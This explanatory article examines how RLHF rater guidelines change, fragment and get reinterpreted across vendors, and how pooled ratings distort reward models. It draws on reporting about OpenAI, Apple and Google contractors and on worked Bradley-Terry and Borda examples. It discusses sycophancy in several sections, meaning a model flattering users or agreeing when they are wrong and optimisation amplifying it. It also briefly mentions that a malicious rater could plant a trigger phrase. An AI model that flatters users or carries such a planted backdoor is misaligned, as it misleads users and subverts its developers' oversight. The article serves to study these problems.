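# Rater collusion and changing guidelines in human feedback for language models

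## How raters' judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. Before RLHF begins, the developer trains the model to predict text from a huge body of writing. This makes the model fluent and gives it a lot of knowledge, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that the model also tends to reproduce whatever patterns the writing held, including harmful speech. So the developer pays people, called raters (research papers also call them annotators, labelers or evaluators), to judge sample answers, and adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Raters work from a guideline, the written instructions on what counts as a better answer.

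Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard method. Its appeal is that people can often recognise a good answer when they could not write one, let alone write a formula for what makes an answer good. Its weakness is that the ratings have to stand in for that missing formula, so anything that distorts them also changes what the model is trained to do.

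### One prompt, from the rating screen to the trained model

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a September investigation for the news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents to describe a current rating job. On Project Lily, hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and sees a user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier chatbot use. The rater summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated answers. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the investigation.

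One instruction guide describes an excellent response as, among other things, "clear, natural and appropriately warm". OpenAI also wants less sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives an example in which ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise assess accuracy.

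Cox quoted no real prompts, to protect his sources, so this example is invented. A user pastes in a business plan for a bakery and asks if it is ready to show the bank. Answer A praises the plan warmly before mentioning that the costs leave out rent. Answer B opens with the missing rent. A rater with "appropriately warm" in mind might give A a six and B a five. A rater who has just reread the material on sycophancy might do the reverse. Both could cite the same guideline to defend their scores.

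According to The Insider's Russian-language account, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the leaked material does not identify the model that these ratings train. The procedure described below is therefore the textbook one, and OpenAI's may differ in detail.

The developer first needs a comparison, which is one rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a simple way to get one from ratings, by pairing the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. More commonly, the rater sees the answers side by side and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which didn't allow ties, and reduced each mark to A or B for training, so the training data didn't distinguish a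 narrow preference from an overwhelming one. The preferred answer may also be poor, since the rater has only judged it better than the other one.

If several raters judged the same pair, the developer may combine their choices, for example by majority vote. The comparisons then go into training a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

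P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The symbols r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), with e about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half.

Suppose the reward model scores the warm bakery answer at 1.2 and the blunt one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted share of raters who would choose the warm answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

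Training works backwards from the raters' choices to the scores. For every comparison, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. The program repeatedly adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, which for any one kind of pair is smallest when the predicted split matches the observed split. So if 69% of raters facing pairs like this one choose the answer that opens with praise, the gap between the two scores moves towards 0.8, whatever their reasons were. The formula doesn't include who the raters were, when they worked or which version of the guideline they used.

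In the last step, the developer trains the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. This penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. Coyne says that almost all of his analysis of raters' role also applies to these methods.

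### Why optimisation can magnify a small bias

A slight preference among raters can become a much stronger habit in the policy. Suppose raters favour answers that open with a compliment by 57 to 43, and the reward model learns to score those answers slightly higher. The policy is trained to maximise its score, not to match the raters' split, so if a compliment reliably raises the score even a little, the policy can learn to open every answer with one.

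*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes an idealised case in which optimisation multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward score and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the starting model in the bakery example opens with praise half of the time and praise earns an extra 0.3 points, with all else equal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that 0.3-point advantage corresponds to the 57–43 lean among raters. The trained model then opens with praise 57% of the time when β is 1, 82% when β is 5 and 95% when β is 10.

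The effect requires the trait to be over-represented among high-scoring answers, and the starting model to show it some of the time but not always. If the model almost never opens with praise, optimisation has little to amplify. But under strong optimisation, rare answers with extremely high scores can dominate, so a trait can spread even when its average score is unremarkable. Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps across a range of models and datasets, including cases where they injected bias on purpose, and found that the gap predicted which way behaviour would move. They study sycophancy, but their central theorem covers any measurable trait of an answer. The extra 0.3 points would have the same effect whether they came from human vanity or from a badly worded paragraph in a guideline.

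### Developer, vendor, rater, reviewer

The developer decides what it wants the model to do and usually buys the ratings from a data vendor. As Lambert describes the process, buyer and vendor sign a contract and then agree on instructions, which are often intricate and full of corner cases. The vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of around $500,000. The two sides use the first weeks to narrow down goals and method, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. Some change in the raters' task is therefore planned, but it matters whether the buyer actually discards the early data.

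On Project Lily, a firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the raters, while Mercor, an AI-training company, handles payment. One anonymous rater said the pay was more than $50 an hour and complained that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. One worker's account isn't enough to establish how often the rules changed or by how much, but it fits Lambert's description of the trade.

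Vendors also recruit people to write instructions, as in Mercor's now-closed job listing, *AI Rater Guidelines Writer (Linguist / Instructional Designer)*. The developer may therefore not be the only author of the text that raters read.

The raters' work then goes to a reviewer, a contractor who checks other contractors. Cox (2026) drew on further documents in a follow-up a week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and one of them put the size of some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers write feedback and look out for raters who have had an AI tool do the job. Their instructions are separate from the raters'. This gives reviewers a good deal of quiet influence. A rater will presumably follow a reviewer's correction even where the guideline supports another reading, and a reviewer with an odd reading of one rule can pass it on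 to everyone whose work they check.

### What human ratings are still for

Human raters no longer supply all of the training signal, and for some skills they supply little. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without anyone reading either. A program can do the same for instructions it can check, such as Lambert's example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Developers also use AI models to compare answers, which is cheaper, and many smaller teams use no human data of their own. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that OpenAI and Anthropic have also relied heavily on practice environments built from imitation apps and on specialists who teach the models their fields.

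Nobody has written a program that checks whether an answer is appropriately warm. Project Lily pays raters to judge qualities like this, including tone, tact and whether the answer addresses what the user wanted. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and Google tells Gemini users that people may read some saved chats.

Some people now work on the standards for rating instead of rating answers themselves. Mercor has advertised for guideline writers and, in its *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* advertisement, for people to write and check rubrics, the lists of criteria for grading an answer. When an AI model applies a rubric, one person's wording can affect a very large number of scores. A careless rater spoils a few comparisons, but a carelessly written criterion skews the score of every answer graded against it in the same direction. The problem also affects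 AI feedback because, as Casper and colleagues observed, the models that give it learned from human-generated data and work from prompts that humans wrote.

It is unknown how much of the signal in any leading model still comes from human raters. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown, and calls good collection practice one of the most opaque parts of the process. He reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series of datasets comes closest. For the commercial models that most people use, outsiders depend on leaks like the ones Cox obtained.

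In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix and those that no version of the method could. They classed most of the problems with raters as fixable. Raters get tired, and piece rates reward cutting corners. Some raters may hold harmful views, and a malicious one could plant a trigger phrase by preferring bad behaviour whenever it appears, though Casper and colleagues were unsure how feasible that was. They judged other problems fundamental: people cannot evaluate hard tasks well, and a single reward model cannot represent people who want different things.

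The survey describes the choice of raters' instructions as an arbitrary decision whose effects nobody had studied in public, and notes that methods at the time treated differences between raters as noise. It calls for companies to disclose, at least to auditors, how they select and train raters, check quality and consistency, and model disagreement. Some of the survey is now dated, and its example models (GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2) have long been superseded, but its disclosure recommendations still apply because companies have mostly not followed them.

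### Drift, collusion, shared error and honest disagreement

If many raters judge pairs of answers like the bakery pair over several months, 70% might choose the warm answer in April and only 50% in June. That drop could have quite different causes.

Guidance drift is a change over time in the guideline, or in how people explain and enforce it, while the developer is still pooling the ratings. For example, reviewers might begin in May to mark raters down for rewarding responses that open with praise, even if the written guideline hasn't changed. This does no harm if the developer discards the April ratings, but it causes problems if the April and June ratings are used to train the same reward model.

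Another possible explanation is rater drift, in which the raters change while the guideline and its enforcement stay the same. For example, a rater who has read four hundred cheerful openings may be tired of them.

Raters collude when they coordinate their judgements instead of making them independently. For example, a group might agree by private message to always pick the shorter answer to save time, with no intent to harm the model.

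A shared error is a mistake that several raters make in the same direction for a common reason, such as collusion or a misleading sentence in the guideline. Casper and colleagues describe a case without collusion, in which raters asked to select text that satisfied certain constraints came to prefer evasive answers.

The direction of raters' mistakes matters more than how many raters make them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about raters under sustained stress. If each rater's lapses are independent and scatter evenly around the right answer, they average out in a large dataset. More data does not help if conditions push judgements persistently one way, even when the raters never influence one another. The paper presents the idea that stress shifts preference ratings in this way as a hypothesis to be tested, not a finding,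 but the statistical argument does not depend on it.

Raters can also disagree honestly about values. One rater may think a nervous first-time baker needs encouragement before criticism, while another thinks it is a disservice to bury the missing rent under compliments. Both have read the guideline, and neither has made a careless mistake. Whether the developer should treat either as wrong depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide, in which case a rater who departs from the developer's view is mistaken by definition. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, in which case a dissenting choice is closer to a vote than to an error. Raters applying a ban on emojis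 are plainly in the first role, but raters judging whether a response is "appropriately warm" could be in any of the three. Until the developer decides which, it cannot tell how much of its raters' disagreement is a defect.

The data cannot show afterwards everything that influenced a rating. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp, and only sometimes a rater's identity. Records of who got which task, the rater's workload and what the rater had read earlier that day are often missing. Any influence that was not recorded with the rating is hidden context, including the guideline version in force if nobody wrote it down.

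## How instructions differ between raters and change over time

Storing the guideline version with every rating would record some of this hidden context, but two raters using the same version can still follow different rules. One may have seen a clarification in the project's chat channel that the other missed, or they may disagree about whether "helpful" means helpful by the developer's standards or the user's. The people who wrote the guideline may also change their minds after reading a few hundred answers.

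Most of the documented cases come from workers and journalists. These cases are better evidence that the instructions changed than that the ratings changed with them.

### Whose opinion is the rater giving?

A vague guideline leaves raters to decide what its words mean, and often whose view of those words to apply. Coyne takes an example from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. The researchers stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when hiring raters. Yet some of their general instructions asked raters only to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could reasonably interpret those three words according to company policy, the standards of the wider community or personal judgement, and might not notice having made a choice.

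Coyne calls the result fragmentation. The ratings that reach the reward model mix guesses about what the developer wants, reports about independent facts, and decisions raters made on their own authority. He argues that many, perhaps most, instructions in RLHF research have this problem.

The instruction "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" could give the rater any of several roles, and more careful wording could clarify which one is meant. Raters who are asked "Which best fits company policy?" stand in for the developer. Raters who are asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" report on other people's opinions, and "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" draws on their own knowledge. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all comes closer to giving raters a vote.

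The developer also needs to know which question its raters were answering before it can clean the data. If they were standing in for the developer, it can reasonably test them with gold questions (tasks whose answers it fixed in advance) and treat disagreement as noise. If they were reporting facts, agreement between raters is still a useful check. But if the aim was to learn what a community thinks, Coyne advises against both checks, because its members really do disagree. The developer should then keep the percentage of raters who gave each answer instead of reducing each item to a majority verdict.

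The bakery example, again with invented numbers, shows how results can mislead when raters interpret instructions differently. Thirty raters consider what OpenAI would want and, with the warnings about sycophancy in mind, only 20% of them choose the warm answer. Another thirty consider what most users would like, and 80% of them choose it. The last thirty follow their own taste and split evenly. The warm answer gets 45 of the 90 votes, which makes the two answers look equally good even though two of the three groups have strong, opposite preferences. If a reviewer then persuades ten people from each of the other two groups to consider OpenAI's wishes instead, and the percentages within each group stay the same, the warm answer drops to 36 votes, or 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind about what OpenAI wants, what users like or what they like themselves.

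Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters in RLHF research so often disagree. He has no measurements to support this and calls for empirical work on how much instructions affect the way raters approach their tasks. The influence of reviewers probably counteracts fragmentation by making ratings more uniform, but it would also ruin an attempt to find out what raters think for themselves.

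Anthropic's early RLHF work had a mild form of this conflict. Its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. But they also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own, though he accepts that it may have been a practical necessity.

His remedy is to split the rating task into separate qualities and collect data on each one differently. Tone is largely up to the developer, so raters should follow its wishes. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, and offensiveness depends on community standards. For politically controversial topics, he thinks a representative group should have real influence. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality when they conflict. But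 someone would at least have to write down what each rating is supposed to mean.

### Apple's guidelines and the 70 updates

Even clear guidelines can change over time. Politico reviewed two sets of guidelines from Transperfect, a contractor where about 200 people in Barcelona annotate data for Apple's AI models. Raters used one set between 2024 and early 2025, and Apple issued the other in March 2025.

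9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises the differences Politico found. The March document no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". Its list of sensitive topics, which already included LGBTQ+ rights and gun control, now also included diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan. It gave more detail on how to handle questions related to Donald Trump but did not change how the model should ultimately behave regarding him.

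Apple told Politico that claims it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false", and added that it updates its topics regularly. Phil Shawe, Transperfect's co-chief executive, also called the claims false, without specifying which ones he meant. He said his firm had received more than 70 updates over the past year and that "none of these changed any policy". AppleInsider, a news site that thought Politico's report very pointed, noted that both companies denied a change in "policy" but did not deny that the guidelines were regularly updated.

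The two sides therefore agree that the text kept changing but disagree about what the changes amounted to. Seventy updates a year is about one every five days.

Ratings can shift even if Shawe is right that the policy stayed the same. Suppose a guideline tells raters to prefer balanced answers on sensitive topics, and a March update adds vaccines to the list. A rater comparing a blunt answer about vaccine safety with a hedged one might choose the blunt answer in February and the hedged one in April. The developer may feel it has only spelled out what it always meant, but the dataset now contains both choices.

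An update can also make ratings more consistent. If the old document didn't mention vaccines, raters were presumably already treating the topic differently from one another, and the new line may have made their ratings more alike. Frequent updates therefore don't show that the data are bad, but the developer has to know which ratings came before each update and decide whether the older ones are still worth using.

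Old versions can also stay in circulation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reports that Apple released version 3.1 of its "Preference Ranking Guidelines" on September 23, 2024, and version 3.2 internally on November 11. Search Engine Land, another trade site, later received a leaked version 3.3 of about 170 pages. Version 3.1 was still on the public web in April 2025, where a rater looking for help could have found it. There is no evidence that anyone worked from it by mistake, or that these were the documents Politico saw.

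Transperfect's count of more than 70 updates far exceeds the three numbered versions, though it may cover several documents or other projects. If even some of the updates came between numbered releases, a later analyst could not tell from "version 3.2" alone which rules a rater was following.

### Google's raters and the rule about skipping

Raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned firm whose workers rate answers from Google's Gemini, could once skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics, to rate it. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that they no longer could. This changed who should judge an answer but not the criteria for a good one. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood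 and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that needed special consent forms.

One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass tasks to someone better qualified. A Google spokesperson replied that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood and could still give useful feedback on formatting, for example. Engadget attributes the order to Google, and Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* also describes an internal Google directive that reached the contractors.

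Google's defence is reasonable if the rating form separates formatting from accuracy. It is weaker if raters must give one overall preference, because a non-expert choosing between two answers about chemotherapy may favour the tidier one. The rule also changed who rates specialist prompts, though not the definition of a better answer. Before December, these prompts went mainly to people who thought themselves competent, and afterwards they went to anyone. The notes could help an analyst separate the two kinds of rating if the developer stores them with the choices and reads them.

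In September 2025, Varsha Bansal of the Guardian reported on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces her article in full. An anonymous rater who had worked on five projects said that guidelines changed too quickly to be enforced consistently. Only one person made that complaint, though others in the article describe specific reversals. A rater on the US west coast said that he had recently been told to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge". This is hard to reconcile with the assurance that raters judge only the parts they understand.

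Rachael Sawyer, who had rated Google's products since March 2024, said the model was previously not allowed to use racial slurs at all. She said that from February 2025 it could repeat a slur that the user had typed, but not produce one unprompted. The Guardian saw a document that GlobalLogic sent to raters in April, which made the same distinction for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence and lies.

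Google told the paper that its policies on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added a clause to its public policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, allowing exceptions where substantial public benefits, for example in art or education, outweighed the harm. Bansal suggests that the clause seems to have codified the new distinction, and that raters may not have known about it. Both accounts could then be true, because Google may have seen one continuous policy while its raters saw their instructions reversed. If Sawyer's dates are right, two months also passed between the change in practice and the April document, and some raters may have applied the old rule during that time.

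Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, described informal changes in her supervisors' instructions. They first told her not to worry about time because quality mattered more than quantity. They soon began reprimanding her for slowness, and two months later one of them asked her to "just get the numbers done". A revision history of the written guideline would probably not show these changes.

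Google told the Guardian, much as it had told Engadget nine months earlier, that raters' judgements help it measure how well its systems are working but do not "directly" affect its algorithms or models. Google may use the ratings only for evaluation, or it may also use them to shape Gemini indirectly, for example by training a reward model. The company didn't say which it meant. Bansal's anonymous rater described choosing between two responses according to guidelines, a task that could serve either RLHF or evaluation.

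Changing guidelines cause problems even when the ratings are used only for evaluation. An unchanged model that repeats users' slurs would get a better safety score after the April document than before it.

### Clarifications that reach only some raters

No guideline covers every case, so raters ask questions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. This is probably close to the best way to handle such questions, because the people who wrote the rules explained them where other raters could read the answers.

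A clarification helps only the raters who see it. Suppose a rater asks whether it is sycophantic to praise a bakery plan that really is good, and the project lead replies that it isn't. Raters who miss the reply, or who join the project later, will use whatever rule they work out for themselves, and all of them would truthfully say that they followed the current guideline.

Instructions on commercial projects can be much messier. For Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a joint article by The Verge and New York Magazine, more than 30 data workers described their jobs. Professionals from several fields complained that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. Chris, a pseudonymous former television writer, said that careful requests for guidance in Mercor's Slack could get a picture of an eye-rolling corgi captioned "Use your judgment", and that people who judged wrongly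 were fired.

Records of such exchanges can also disappear. When Mercor ended a project for Meta and invited the workers to do the same job for less pay, thousands joined a new Slack workspace. Only two channels remained, the help and support rooms were gone, and workers could no longer message each other directly. One graphic designer recalled people asking what they were supposed to do and whether they had to repeat their earlier assessments. These workers were tagging videos, but an RLHF project run the same way would also lose its clarifications.

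Mercor's spokesperson said that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something closer to a full-time job. This explains why projects ended abruptly, but not why the instructions were contradictory.

In a first-person account in Longreads (2026), a writer describes working on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Guidance came partly through a 24-hour Zoom call, where workers queued to discuss a task with a reviewer. When a project ended, the Slack channel disappeared and the writer lost access to the shared documents. The companies may keep copies, but advice that a reviewer gives aloud in a Zoom call is unlikely to be recorded with the rating it influenced, and workers who have lost access cannot help to reconstruct it.

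Training can also be uneven. AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they are not adequately trained. The survey covers data work in general, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Workers without proper training have to learn the rules some other way, such as from a colleague or an old example.

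### One document, many vendors

A large developer may also send the same kind of work to several vendors. The Guardian reported that, besides GlobalLogic, Google has used Accenture and, in the past, Appen. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. Some of these intermediaries employ staff in offices, and others pay independent contractors by the task.

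Each vendor has to turn the developer's document into training sessions, tests and feedback from reviewers. One firm's trainers might teach that "concise" means under 100 words, while another's teach that it means no repetition. If a developer then pools the two sets of ratings, differences in training may look like differences in the raters' taste.

SOMO's count shows how many firms could be reinterpreting a guideline, but not whether they do. A developer could check this cheaply by sending the same few hundred comparisons to each vendor. If the vendors' majority choices differ by more than chance would explain, the developer could then compare their training materials.

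### Criteria that change once people see the answers

Developers often revise a guideline because of what they learn from the ratings. People across the industry described the usual cycle to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, buys a batch of data from chemists, pauses the work to see how the data affects the model, and then asks for something slightly different. OpenAI also revised its InstructGPT instructions during that project.

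Guidelines may need revising even when they were planned well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which people tried to define a good answer. People need criteria before they can grade answers, but they discover their criteria by grading, a problem the paper calls "criteria drift".

The study involved nine industry practitioners who used language models in real products. Because their own data might be confidential, the researchers gave them a task adapted from a real application. They used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic tests of a model's outputs. They could write criteria themselves, ask a language model to suggest some, or begin by grading at least five outputs as good or bad. While they graded, EvalGen generated candidate tests for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for another language model, and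 picked those that best matched the person's grades. It then reported how closely the chosen tests agreed with the person.

Even participants who started by grading outputs refined their criteria as they graded more, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Some criteria also seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen. Shankar and colleagues concluded that people can't completely determine the criteria before judging outputs.

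That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one task. The participants were also developers who could change their own rules, whereas a paid rater normally has to apply someone else's, so the finding applies most directly to people who write guidelines. Someone who writes guidelines after reading 20 sample answers will probably want to change them after reading 2,000, and by then raters may have worked through several batches. Participants could correct their old grades themselves, but a guideline author has to pay people to do it.

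Newer guidelines aren't necessarily better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria that domain experts, lay users and language models wrote before and after seeing outputs. It also found drift, but some of the experts' and lay users' themes became less common after they saw outputs, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to peculiarities of the outputs shown.

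The reason a guideline changed affects what a developer should do with its old ratings. If the guideline's author now understands the task better, the early ratings rest on a cruder standard and the developer might discard them. If the author merely reacted to one odd batch, the revised guideline may suit the next batch worse than the original did. For example, after a week of gushing answers about bakeries, an author might add a rule against opening with praise. Once a later version of the model has stopped gushing, raters following that rule would penalise an ordinary kind word to a nervous beginner.

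Some researchers now change the criteria on purpose. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria to a rubric during training as new errors appear. A language model, not a human rater, proposes the additions based on comparisons between pairs of answers. The final rubrics put more emphasis than the original human-written ones on evidence, practicality and resistance to gaming, for instance by penalising answers that list too many items. The paper presents this as a more comprehensive standard, but its description of the changes comes from another language model's comparison of the rubrics.

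*RubricCraft* (October 2026) surveys existing rubric methods and finds that an expert or a model writes the rubric once and everyone then treats it as correct. RubricCraft instead tests each rubric on attempted answers and repairs the criteria that fail. Repairing a rubric before scoring begins does not create guidance drift, but if the repair comes halfway through, the developer has to rescore the earlier answers or keep the two sets separate. Rescoring is fairly cheap when a language model does the grading, but with human raters it means paying for the same judgements twice.

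### When the raters themselves move

Ratings can change even when the guideline and its enforcement stay the same. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer ran the same evaluation of generated text on different days of the week, using raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of problems in text evaluation, reports that the results could differ from day to day. The survey also cites the study as evidence that it took expert evaluators, such as English teachers, to tell human writing from a model's.

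This may not be rater drift. An open marketplace has different raters on Monday morning than on Saturday night, so the average could change even if each person rated consistently. Language models in 2021 also wrote much worse than today's, and vetted contractors on a months-long project are a more stable group than marketplace raters. The result still shows that a gap between two batches of ratings doesn't prove that someone changed the instructions.

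Working conditions could also shift a rater's standards. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that, six months into the job, her limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of around 500 words. With half the time, a rater may start to reward answers that merely look right, though this rater's account does not show whether her ratings changed. The same concern motivates Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposed audit of rater state, described later with other detection methods.

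To tell whether individual raters have changed how they judge or the group of raters has changed, a developer needs the same people to judge the same items again under the same rules. Developers can plan for this with an anchor set, a fixed group of tasks that raters repeat at intervals.

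## What a reward model learns when raters followed different instructions

An anchor set can show a developer that its raters' standards have changed. A developer without one will probably pool all its ratings to train one reward model. That model gives each answer a single score, so it ranks the answers in a single order. If two versions of a guideline rank the same answers differently, the model's ranking can match at most one version, and it may match neither.

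### Two guidelines and three answers

Suppose users ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and it gives either a full answer with figures, a partial answer with a general warning, or a refusal. Version 1 of the guideline ranks the full answer first, the partial answer second, and the refusal last. Version 2 ranks the partial answer first, the refusal second, and the full answer last. Sixty percent of the ratings follow version 1, and the other 40% follow version 2. Assume for simplicity that every rater applies their version perfectly and that each pair of answers comes up equally often.

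The table gives the share of ratings in which the answer on the left beats the one at the top.

| | Full | Partial | Refusal | Average wins, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Partial | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model gives the partial answer the highest score, although raters prefer the full answer to it in 60% of ratings. The partial answer scores higher because it always beats refusals, while the full answer loses to them in 40% of ratings. The model's order is therefore partial, full, refusal, which follows neither guideline, since version 1 puts the full answer first and version 2 puts it last.

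Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares scores the partial answer about 0.31 points above the full one. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose the partial answer over the full one, when only 40% did. Optimisation then magnifies this error. Under Shapira and colleagues' idealised rule, a policy that starts by giving all three answers equally often would end up giving the partial one about 95% of the time when β is 10.

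If the developer removes refusals from the comparisons, the full answer beats the partial answer in 60% of the remaining ratings and scores 0.41 points higher, even though no rater has changed their opinion. The two answers tie when exactly half of all comparisons are between the full answer and the partial one. A developer can therefore reverse the ranking just by changing which answers it shows to raters. It may do so by accident, because a newer policy that rarely refuses will produce fewer refusals for raters to compare.

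### Why average wins decide the order

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the painkiller example follows a general rule. When hidden context affects the ratings, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the alternatives on average.

This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's total predicted wins match the total wins raters gave it, even if the predictions for individual pairs are off. In the painkiller example, the reward model predicts that the partial answer will beat the full one 58% of the time and the refusal 82% of the time. The true shares are 40% and 100%, but both pairs add up to 140%. Since a higher score raises an answer's predicted wins against every rival, an answer with more real wins must get a higher score.

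The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model free to give any answer any score. Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly. Developers don't show raters every possible pair equally often, which is why the proportion of refusals mattered above. The result is more useful for judging which way pooled ratings shift a reward model's scores than for predicting how a particular product will behave.

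Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds independent random noise of the same kind to every answer, the reward model normally still ranks answers by their average value. Random rater mistakes spread evenly across answers would fit that description. A guideline change usually doesn't fit it, because it affects some answers but not others. Version 2 reversed the preference about full answers but kept the preference for partial answers over refusals.

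Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they badly need.

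More data can't always solve this. Suppose half of the raters gain 3 points of value from an answer and the rest lose 1, for an average of +1. In a second case, half gain 1 and the rest lose 3, for an average of −1. If raters compare the answer with a neutral one worth zero, both cases produce a 50–50 split, and no method could distinguish them using the comparisons alone. The same applies to guidelines. Raters following version 2 might mark full answers down because they are dangerous or because they are slightly too long, and the recorded choices would look identical.

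Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If just over a third of the version 1 raters falsely marked refusals as better than partial answers, the partial answer would lose enough wins for the full answer, their favourite, to come first.

### Anthropic's two instructions

The best-known public dataset of this kind contains two instructions by design. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's raters talked with a model and chose between two replies at each step. Some raters asked for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which counts as the worse one in training.

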